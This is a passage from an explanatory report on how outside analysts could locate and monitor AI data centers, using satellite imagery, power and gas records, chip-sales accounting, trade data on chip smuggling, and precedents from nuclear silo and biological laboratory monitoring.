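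Teague and colleagues consider how thermal, optical and radar imaging could reveal data centers on the seabed. They consider thermal detection of a working server capsule unlikely outside shallow, calm water, because the heat disperses before it reaches the surface. They find optical and radar images most useful during construction and maintenance, which require shipyards that can make pressure vessels and ships that can lay heavy cables. About 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can install the power cables such a site would need. A metal ship shows up well in radar images against open water, and an analyst can compare its position with the signals that commercial ships broadcast.

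On land, radar is much less useful for showing whether a completed site is running. It does not measure temperature, and an idle chiller has nearly the same shape as a working one. Radar mainly helps to date the stages before operation.

### Electricity and gas records

An electricity meter measures a site's power use directly, while thermal images give only indirect evidence of it. The utility and the customer both have the meter readings, but utilities normally keep them confidential. A government may be able to demand readings for sites in its own country, but not for those in a rival country. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore list utilities' cooperation as a requirement for monitoring power consumption.

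Even a monthly electricity total shows a site's average power draw. A site that drew 100 MW throughout a 30-day month would use 72,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). A bill for 50,400 MWh would mean an average of 70 MW, within the usual range that Epoch AI gives for data centers of that capacity. But the total would be the same if the site had run at full power for 21 days and then shut down. Distinguishing these cases requires daily or hourly readings.

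Public grid data are much less precise because they usually cover whole regions. In a region using 50,000 MW, a new 100 MW site would increase demand by 0.2%, less than an ordinary change in the weather does. A gigawatt site in a small region might be noticeable, particularly if it started or stopped suddenly. Utilities occasionally disclose more. For example, Memphis's utility said xAI was receiving 150 MW.

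Electricity from on-site turbines need not pass through the utility's meter, so at a site like Colossus the grid reading alone could miss a large part of the load. Analysts can estimate that part from the turbines' gas consumption. If the turbines convert 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, a steady 100 MW requires about 650,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day. Half that flow would suggest an output of somewhat less than 50 MW, because turbines are less efficient at part load.

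The pipeline operator, the gas supplier and the customer know how much gas a data center's gas-fired power plant receives. In the United States, interstate pipeline companies must also publish the quantities they schedule for delivery at individual points, so an outsider can track a plant's gas use if it has its own delivery point. If the plant buys from a local gas utility, its use is counted in the utility's total and can't be separated out. Gas use also overstates the data center's load if the plant sells some of its electricity to the grid.

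### Training and other steady loads

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computing site's power use as high, continuous and nearly flat across day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large refrigerated buildings and factories that run continuously show the same flat pattern. Mines are especially easy to confuse with AI sites. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, and some reach 500 MW.

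These look-alikes matter less when an analyst already knows that a building is an AI data center. A flat load of 80 MW is then strong evidence that the data center is running, but only weak evidence that it is training a model. Use of finished models tends to rise and fall with the working day, but a company can flatten the load by serving users in several time zones or running other jobs in the quiet hours. Some bitcoin mines also have uneven loads because they shut down when electricity prices peak.

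Power readings taken every second or faster could reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so their power consumption can rise and fall together. Power should also drop sharply if an interruption halts the whole run, and stay low until the run restarts. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The machines in a bitcoin mine work independently, so the failure of one barely changes the site's total power consumption.

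Power-quality monitors, which record disturbances in voltage and current, might pick up some of this from outside the site. Sensors in nearby homes could in principle detect distortion from a data center's power supplies. But bitcoin miners use similar electronics, many other loads distort the supply, and the effect weakens with distance. The detailed readings that would best distinguish training belong to the operator and perhaps the utility. The operator can smooth the swings with batteries or by running dummy calculations on idle chips. It has an ordinary reason to do so, since sudden changes of tens of megawatts strain the grid.

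## Chip sales, trade records, procurement and staff

Cooling counts, permits and thermal images all describe buildings that an analyst has already found. Chip sales can be used to estimate how much computing capacity is elsewhere. A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, and most of them publish financial accounts. An analyst can estimate how many chips they have sold, convert the total to H100-equivalents, and subtract the capacity of every known site. The remainder is capacity that exists but that the analyst hasn't located.

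### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total number of AI chips sold. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. For example, this revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If 80% of it came from H100s and the similar H200s at $28,000 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Using Epoch AI's price range for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, the estimate would be between 2.6 and 3.3 million.

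In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Counting each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's in H100-equivalents. The Hopper figure is the weaker test of the model, because Epoch AI had raised the Hopper prices in its model partly to fit what Huang said.

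There is less evidence on other chip designers. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI infers the number from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, and uses large known data centers to set a minimum for their number. This makes the accounting slightly circular, since the same Amazon site can be used to estimate both the total and the amount subtracted from it.

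### How much Epoch AI has located

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (June 2026) compares the computing capacity at known sites with total chip sales. On 31 March 2026, the sites in Epoch AI's database were operating 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumed that buyers take three months to install them. On that assumption, the known sites held 26% of the total, and the other 15 million had not been located.

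Coverage was about 15% when Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025. It had risen to 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated it at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

That interval is wide because both the total and the located capacity are uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, or about 1.4 on either side of the central estimate. If the located capacity had an independent error of the same size, the interval around 46% would run from about 28% to 75%, close to the published one. (This is an illustration, not Epoch AI's calculation.) Errors at individual sites partly cancel when an analyst adds up a hundred sites, but a wrong assumption about Google's chips, for example, would shift the estimates for every Google site in the same direction.

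Timing adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, but some wait more than three months for a building or a power connection. It does not subtract retired chips, but expects this to matter little because most of the stock is recent.

### Unlocated chips are not necessarily hidden

When the database launched, Epoch AI had found facilities accounting for roughly 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. TechSpot misreported this as the share held by a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities. It would be just as wrong to call the remaining 85% or so hidden.

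Epoch AI deliberately leaves many sites out of its database. It prioritizes the largest, includes few that opened before 2024, and began with those in the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in the September 2026 database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats Epoch AI's figures for China as a lower bound.

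The owners of most chips that haven't been located are also well known. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It assigns chips to owners using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of major purchases. These companies are open about having the chips but seldom publish how many are in each building.

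The accounting check is therefore a poor way to detect a single secret site. xAI's Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, when it was the largest AI data center in the world. A secret site of that size would be just over 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents unlocated in March 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips in its database of chip owners. The error had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, five times Colossus 1's capacity. The number of unlocated chips sets an upper limit on what anyone could be hiding, but the limit is currently far too high to be reassuring. Accounts of a single country or buyer are more promising, because the same number of missing chips would be a larger share of the total.

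### Planned data centers in Xinjiang

Investment approvals and tenders can show who intends to buy chips, and where. In July 2025, Bloomberg used these records and company filings to investigate data centers planned in China's western deserts. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services.

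The plans called for more than 115,000 H100s or H200s, which US export controls at the time barred from sale to China. According to TipRanks, operators in Xinjiang meant to put most of them in one compound. H100s and H200s have the same peak performance, so the total would be about 115,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half of what Colossus 1 had that February. The chips would need about 160 MW, based on the IT power per chip that Epoch AI gives for the H100s at Colossus 1. Analysts could later compare that figure with the cooling equipment on the ground.

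An approval is evidence of a plan, and a tender is stronger evidence because it shows that somebody is preparing to spend money. The reporters also confirmed a data center construction site outside Yiwu County, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. But the project documents did not reveal how the operators would obtain the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that they had obtained them. The word "secures" in the headline therefore goes well beyond the article's own findings. US officials doubted that China could assemble so many banned chips. Nvidia said that an efficient data center could not be built on smuggled products, though it has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling.

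### What customs records can trace

Customs agencies record the value of goods crossing a border under standard product codes. These codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, so analysts must combine customs records with other evidence. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, for example, combines customs data with domestic production data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

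A sudden rise in trade can also be informative, but it usually has more than one explanation. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware, which credits Lennart Heim with noticing the figures, asked whether Malaysia was entering the market for AI cloud services or serving as a conduit to China. Lawful demand could be large. Epoch AI now lists a site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, as the fifth largest in the world by IT power, at 473 MW. Filling it would take about 226,000 B200 chips, or about $10 billion of hardware at $45,000 per chip.

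A shipment's value is also an uncertain guide to its computing capacity. The Taiwanese exports would have contained about 42,000 chips, or 105,000 H100-equivalents, if they had all been GB200 servers at that price, but only 54,000 H100s if they had all been H100 servers at $35,000 per chip.

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is plausible because smugglers have a reason to disguise the cargo as it leaves Malaysia, while selling the chips inside China is legal. Such a gap can also arise without smuggling, because importing countries generally record where goods originated, and exporting countries record where they are going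 next. If a Malaysian server passes through Hong Kong, China may record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

Records of individual shipments can identify the companies involved. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, used trade data to trace six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies. The six shipments were worth only $642,060 in total, enough for perhaps 20 to 60 chips.

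C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also searched six months of government records and trade data. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The companies it examined include Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that is reportedly Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports.

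Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed is a small-scale example of the accounting check. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so are a much larger share of the company's chips than a secret site's chips would be of the world's total, but some could be in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling allows for the possibility that none went to China.

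Tracing chips to a country does not show who uses them. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. No chips would have entered China. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing abroad.

Governments have access to more than published statistics. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments look for chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centers need, and that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. The paper notes that a country could evade the import check by making its own chips or using older ones, and that buyers could evade the bank check by using shell companies.

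### Estimating how many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

To reach this figure, Epoch AI first collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total downward for false or exaggerated allegations and upward for undetected smuggling. Its central assumptions are that 80% of the reporting is accurate and that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Applying these assumptions to every case would give 282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25, or about 900,000, but Epoch AI also discounts the largest cases individually, which lowers its median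 to 530,000.

The detection rate is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows a range of 10% to 80%. Megaspeed and a case involving the American server maker Super Micro Computer account for 89% of the alleged capacity on the list, so the estimate also depends heavily on how many of the chips in those two cases reached China.

The second method starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, using a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for an ordinary vendor, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid vendors. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

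Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their simulated results, which narrowed the interval. That is justified only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent, and some of the same cases appear in both. Agreement with earlier estimates is also weaker support than it looks. For example, the analyst Aqib Zakaria had estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and Epoch AI's market model follows the same work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine export controls significantly.

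Court cases provide a partial check. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro over servers worth $2.5 billion (Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), 2026), which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. However, Epoch AI says the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for the same months. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, these sums would be 29,000 and 8,500 H100-equivalents, or 4% and 1% of its estimate for all smuggling. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

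Those are still allegations. Epoch AI attributes only one quantity, 1,776 H100s, to a plea deal, in a case against a company called Hao Global. The case is strong evidence that smuggling happens, but the chips amount to less than 0.3% of the estimated total.

The gap in the Malaysian trade data is a more useful check on the scale because it doesn't depend on anyone being caught. At the Super Micro rate, $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only one route, so a total of several hundred thousand is plausible. But an analyst can't simply add the Malaysian figure to those from the court cases, because some servers may appear in both.

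### Who operates data centers outside the United States

A data center's operator may be foreign even when the center's location is public. This matters because the operator keeps the records and may have to answer to its home government as well as the host country's. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries. The dataset excludes the United States but includes China, though they warn that coverage there is poor.

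In 2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They took no data from Perplexity's summaries and reviewed every entry manually. For each project they recorded 26 variables, including the operator, the investment and any delays.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share of the value was 56%. Projects run by Chinese companies, inside and outside China, made up 8% of the total number and 5% of the value. Projects run by domestic companies in other countries made up 11% of the value.

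No operator could be identified for 36% of the value. American companies' share would stay at 48% if they operated none of that portion and rise to 84% if they operated all of it. The search wording may also have favored projects that governments promoted as national achievements over ordinary commercial ones.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and calculate that the US government might claim jurisdiction over 76% of global capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The calculation uses investment as a measure of computing capacity and assumes that the sample is representative, which is doubtful given the gaps in China. Even with jurisdiction over an operator, the government might not be able to obtain the operator's records.

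### Job advertisements, patents and publications

Staff and researchers leave public traces too, apart from anything they report as whistleblowers. If a company advertises for technicians with experience of liquid-cooled AI servers in a small town where it has no known data center, an analyst would have good reason to look at recent satellite images of the area. But the company may be hiring for a site it never builds, or for somebody else's building. Patents can show what a laboratory was working on, but patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, which is long enough for a company to build a data center.

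Research papers sometimes name the chips that developers used to train a model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, checked the documentation of its 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026. Its analysis, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, found that many leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose training documents disclosed the use of Huawei's Ascend chips.

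Press reports have often said that DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, also trains on Ascend chips, but its model documentation and technical reports don't confirm this. The omission doesn't refute the press reports, since many developers don't disclose their hardware. The survey covers only downloadable models, so it reveals little about companies that keep their best models private. Papers that name the chips might still omit their location.

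A sudden lack of publications can be a clue to secret work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb. The same inference is much weaker for AI because companies have commercial reasons to stop publishing. For example, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training computation out of its 2023 technical report, even though it was openly selling access to the model. Researchers may also stop publishing because they have changed jobs or subjects.

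Flyorov's success does not show how often such inferences are right, and DeepSeek's documents do not settle the claim about its chips. To measure how reliable these inferences are, analysts would have to record all their predictions about a laboratory's chips or projects in advance and compare them, including those that came to nothing, with later disclosures such as SpaceX's filing on Colossus 2.

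## The record of open-source monitoring at nuclear and biological sites

Analysts who monitor nuclear sites have published many claims based on commercial satellite images, and governments have later confirmed or contradicted some of them. China's new missile silos are an especially useful case for checking such claims because researchers reported the silos while they were still under construction, and American officials published their own assessments over the next four years.

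### The silo fields near Yumen and Hami

For decades, China had only about 20 silos, or vertical launch shafts, for its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). On 30 June 2021, the *Washington Post* reported that Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth had found more than 100 new ones under construction in China's western desert after studying commercial images for weeks (reprinted in Anchorage Daily News, *China is building more than 100 new missile silos*, 2021).

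Lewis and Eveleth, in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, counted 120 construction sites near Yumen, in Gansu province, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbor. They couldn't see a finished silo at any of them. They identified the sites by the shelters over them, which matched those at Jilantai, a missile training area where parts of a silo had been lying outside a shelter. Older images of some Yumen sites also showed a circular excavation before the shelter went up. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected each possible launch control center to ten sites.

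The shelters that hid the silos were much easier to see than the silos themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes the most common type as an air-inflated dome, like those over indoor tennis courts, covering about 4,125 square meters. Such a dome fills about 460 pixels in the 3 m resolution images that Lewis and Eveleth used. A shaft 6 m wide, like one that crews dug at Jilantai, would be two pixels across.

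The 3 m images came from the American company Planet, whose satellites photograph most land almost every day. Lewis and Eveleth say they couldn't have found the site without images that covered such a wide area so often. A sharp image covers only about 30 square miles, so covering the whole of Gansu would have taken about 5,500 of them. Once analysts knew where the field was, about 23 would have covered its 700 square miles.

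Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists soon found a second field near Hami, 380 km to the northwest. The federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports domes over at least 14 silos there and cleared soil for another 19. Korda estimated that the field would eventually have about 110 silos, inferring more than two-thirds of them from the outline of an almost perfect 3 km grid. On 12 August, a US Air Force research institute disclosed a potential third field at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

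The discovery at Yumen was also late. Lewis and Eveleth first told people that construction had begun after February 2021, then found from older images that it had begun in March 2020. They had "simply overlooked" the earlier work. By October 2020, crews had put up 11 solid shelters like the first four at Jilantai, so shelters of a known type stood in open desert for at least eight months before any outside analyst reported them. The announcement came about 15 months after construction began at Yumen, but less than five months after it began at Hami, where analysts already knew what to look for.

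### The wind farm explanation

Not everyone accepted that these were silos. Press TV (2021), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that some people in China thought they might be wind turbine foundations. Liu and Huang, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, quoted Chinese military observers who thought silos were obsolete and too vulnerable to attack. The editor of Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Lewis an amateur for suggesting that the silos were for the DF-41, a missile designed to travel by road (*WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41*, 2021). But the editor didn't deny that China was building silos, and advised it to "neither confirm nor deny" the reports.

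Lewis thought that China might be building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would have to destroy every silo without knowing which were loaded. This is a plausible answer to the objection about vulnerability. In the late 1970s, the United States had a similar plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, and China had built decoy silos before.

Pearls and Irritations' *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy* (2023) still argued two years later that the construction was for wind turbines. It said the air domes were just as likely to be connected with other construction, and pointed out that silos are supposed to be about 10 km apart. Lewis and Eveleth had also noticed the close spacing, but they took it as a clue to how China would use the silos, because they thought the layout looked much more like the American shell game than like China's older silo fields.

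By the time that article appeared, there was much better evidence against the wind-turbine explanation. The Federation of American Scientists had examined another site in China with a similar pattern but much shorter spacing, where sharper images showed small structures for windmills that looked nothing like the domes. By late 2021, crews had also removed more than 40 shelters, at least 29 of them at Yumen. This exposed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with small auxiliary buildings and access roads wide enough for missile trucks to turn. At Jilantai, a satellite had photographed what appeared to be crews loading a missile.

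According to Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?*, an engineer named James Lewis studied a year of images and found that a wind farm was also going up around the silos. The Federation of American Scientists saw some evidence of this at Yumen too, and notes that some American silos have windmills nearby. Someone who saw only a later image of the turbines could have wrongly concluded that the critics were right.

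The domes alone were weaker evidence than the hatches. Sports clubs buy similar domes, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that identical domes show a connection between sites but don't prove that the same work happens under each. A radar image of one dome at Yumen showed the frame of its airlock and the outlines of some structures inside, but little that analysts could identify. The Federation also warns of confirmation bias, particularly if there are relevant sites that nobody has found. Analysts who search for domes may miss any silos that China builds under something else.

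### What official reports confirmed

In August 2021, the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Charles Richard, said that commercial imagery had revealed two Chinese missile fields and that "Each has nearly 120 ICBM silos," according to The Washington Times (2021). In its report that year, the Pentagon counted at least three fields, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon said in its 2023 report that China had probably completed the fields in 2022, with at least 300 silos in all, and had loaded missiles into some of them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *DOD's New China Report Details CCP's Growing Military Arsenal*).

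The researchers' counts were about right. They had estimated 230 silos at Yumen and Hami, compared with just under 240 in Richard's statement. His statement may not be independent confirmation, since he credited commercial imagery with the discovery. But the US government has its own satellites, and Strategic Command had already said that the public was only now discovering "what we have been saying all along".

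The researchers were less successful at predicting which missiles the silos would hold. Lewis and Eveleth expected DF-41s, but the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles of the older DF-31 class. The difference matters because missiles can carry different numbers of warheads. The Federation of American Scientists calculated in 2021 that filling the two fields would raise the number of warheads on Chinese ICBMs from about 185 to 415 if each new missile carried one warhead, or to 875 if the new missiles were DF-41s carrying three each. A count of silos does not show which missiles or how many warheads they hold, just as a count of chillers does not show which chips a data center uses.

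Satellite images have not shown whether the silos are loaded either. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) writes that his team regularly monitors all three fields and has not found enough evidence to corroborate the Pentagon's figure. He suggests that the figure may come from human sources or intercepted communications. The Pentagon also reported that corruption had led to malfunctioning lids on some silos, a fault that satellite images may not reveal.

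Lewis's idea of a shell game also remains unproven. The three fields can hold up to 320 missiles, so 100 loaded silos would be about a third of the total. That would be consistent with a plan to leave many silos empty, but also with China not having finished loading them.

### How the IAEA uses satellite images

The silo researchers had no help from China, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally starts with a country's own declarations. The IAEA is the United Nations body that checks whether countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, divides the agency's information into three streams: what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and other material, including open sources. The agency compares them and reaches a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

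Satellite images are one way to check a declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that countries must give the IAEA design information about their nuclear facilities, such as floor plans. Inspectors compare this information with satellite images and with what they see and measure on site during and after construction. They look for layouts that would make it easy to hide a violation. They also need accurate plans to decide how to inspect the facility, for example where to put cameras and which areas to measure.

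If an image shows a building missing from the declaration, the agency can ask the country what the building is. It usually can't conclude much from the image alone, since the building might have no nuclear purpose (it could be a canteen, for example). Many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires them to also declare non-nuclear buildings next to nuclear ones. The protocol lets inspectors visit such buildings at 24 hours' notice and, in most circumstances, almost any other location in the country. There they can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for particles of uranium or plutonium, which no satellite could detect.

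Satellite images matter more when inspectors can't get in, and North Korea has not admitted any inspectors since 2009. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, 2019) notes that the IAEA can analyze satellite images in-house and that it cited them, along with other open sources, in its 2018 report on the country.

The IAEA also has a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements, photographs and videos twice a day. Software tags each item with a country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand. Krawec says this takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

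Documents can reveal what images miss, as a case in Syria shows. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can block radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. The Syrian agency also stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a secret nuclear reactor. Baker cites the case as an example of how a country that has to make declarations can contradict itself.

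Open-source analysts were also late to identify the reactor at Dair Alzour in Syria. They did so in October 2007, a month after Israel bombed it, although a commercial satellite had photographed the building in 2003. Syria had hidden the reactor's shape under ordinary-looking walls and a flat roof. Nobody outside had a reason to examine this one plain building, unlike the 120 similar structures arranged in a regular pattern at Yumen.

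### Baker's review of arms control verification

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreements and found that the strongest widely used verification system for each had no known major failure. For agreements that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, that system was IAEA inspections with an Additional Protocol. For agreements that limit American and Soviet or Russian missiles and other weapons, it was the verification used for the INF Treaty, START I and New START. For bans on nuclear tests, it was a network of some 300 sensor stations that listen for nuclear explosions and sample the air for their traces.

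This record is good but small. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected all of them. A system that detects only 37% of attempts would still have a 5% chance of detecting three out of three. The count also omits any violation that nobody detected. Countries can decline the Additional Protocol, and one that planned to cheat would have good reason to do so.

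The IAEA's monitoring was weaker before the Additional Protocol, and its record was worse. The agency concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in undeclared facilities while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. According to Baker, every country with such a secret program either gave it up or was found out before it had a weapon.

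Even the strong systems depended on much more than satellites. Under the three missile treaties, each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were, and inspectors visited to count and measure them. Each side also had to share data from its missile tests, which the other could compare with its own radar tracking. IAEA inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and Baker thinks these tips are irreplaceable. It aims for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility, but it has no comparably thorough method of its own for finding secret facilities.

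The first American–Soviet arms agreements, in 1972, officially relied only on satellites for verification, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as a cover for spying. Those agreements limited missile launchers and missile defenses, which are large enough to count from space. A 2002 treaty limited warheads, which satellites can't count because a missile looks the same from above whether it carries one or three. The treaty had no inspections of its own, and American intelligence agencies concluded that they couldn't confidently check Russian compliance once the inspections under START I ended.

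The treaties also made satellite monitoring easier. The 1972 agreements banned interference with monitoring, and some later ones required a country to open a roof so that a satellite could photograph the missiles inside. Some missile types also had to have distinguishing features. No comparable rules currently help outside observers monitor AI data centers.

Nuclear material is unusually easy to track because it is scarce and gives off radiation. Producing it is the hardest step in making a bomb, so an inspector who can account for all of a country's uranium and plutonium has strong evidence that the country isn't building one. No comparable material exists for biological weapons.

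### Why a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine plant

A biological weapons factory and a vaccine factory can both grow microbes in steel fermenters, concentrate them, and dry or freeze the product. Some vaccines consist of killed germs, so the manufacturer first has to grow the dangerous live form. Both factories also need filtered air, backup power and waste treatment. The main difference is what the workers do with the product, which happens indoors.

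The starting material is also hard to trace. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can in principle become a trillion in 20 hours, so a program can begin with a single vial. Inspectors can't account for it as they do for plutonium, because a program doesn't need to divert a large stock.

Satellite images can still show some useful things. A high-containment laboratory, one built for the most dangerous germs, keeps its air pressure below that outside and filters the air that leaves. This takes a lot of machinery, some of which may be on the roof, where satellites can see it. Images can also show fences, guard posts, roads between secure and ordinary parts of a site, and when new construction took place. A military fence around a laboratory is a reason to ask questions, but many countries study dangerous germs at military sites to defend against them. The Biological Weapons Convention,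 which bans biological weapons, allows such work.

### New buildings at Sergiev Posad-6

Sergiev Posad-6, northeast of Moscow, is a Russian military research center where the Soviet Union worked on smallpox as a weapon. In October 2024, the *Washington Post* published an analysis of satellite images that showed major construction there since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The newspaper counted ten new buildings totaling more than 250,000 square feet. Several had signs of high-containment laboratories, including dozens of rooftop air-handling units. The site also had tighter security and what appeared to be its own power plant.

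The images are strong evidence of an expansion, fairly good evidence of high containment, and much weaker evidence of a weapons program. Russia has said it is preparing for bioterrorism and future epidemics, and a laboratory for that purpose would need the same air-handling units. Dozens of high-containment laboratories operate openly around the world. The best grounds for suspicion are the site's history and its military owner, which analysts know about from former insiders and documents.

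Analysts could have been more confident if the buildings had included something a defensive laboratory has little use for, such as a large plant for filling munitions, but even then the equipment might have been indoors and out of view. The images also couldn't show which germs the laboratories held, or whether they held any yet.

### Hospital car parks in Wuhan

Other researchers have tried to detect an outbreak itself. In June 2020, Elaine Nsoesie, Benjamin Rader and colleagues released a non-peer-reviewed preprint, *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China indicates early disease activity in the Fall of 2019*. They counted cars in hospital parking lots in satellite images from January 2018 to April 2020, and measured how often people in the area searched for "cough" and "diarrhea" on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Both rose from late summer 2019, months before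 China reported the first cases of COVID-19. Five of the six hospitals had their highest relative traffic in September or October.

The data were too sparse to support this conclusion. The researchers obtained 140 counts from 111 images, an average of less than one count per hospital per month, so a single busy day could account for a peak. The number of cars at a hospital also varies for reasons unrelated to a new virus, including the day of the week, the time of day, building work and the spread of car ownership.

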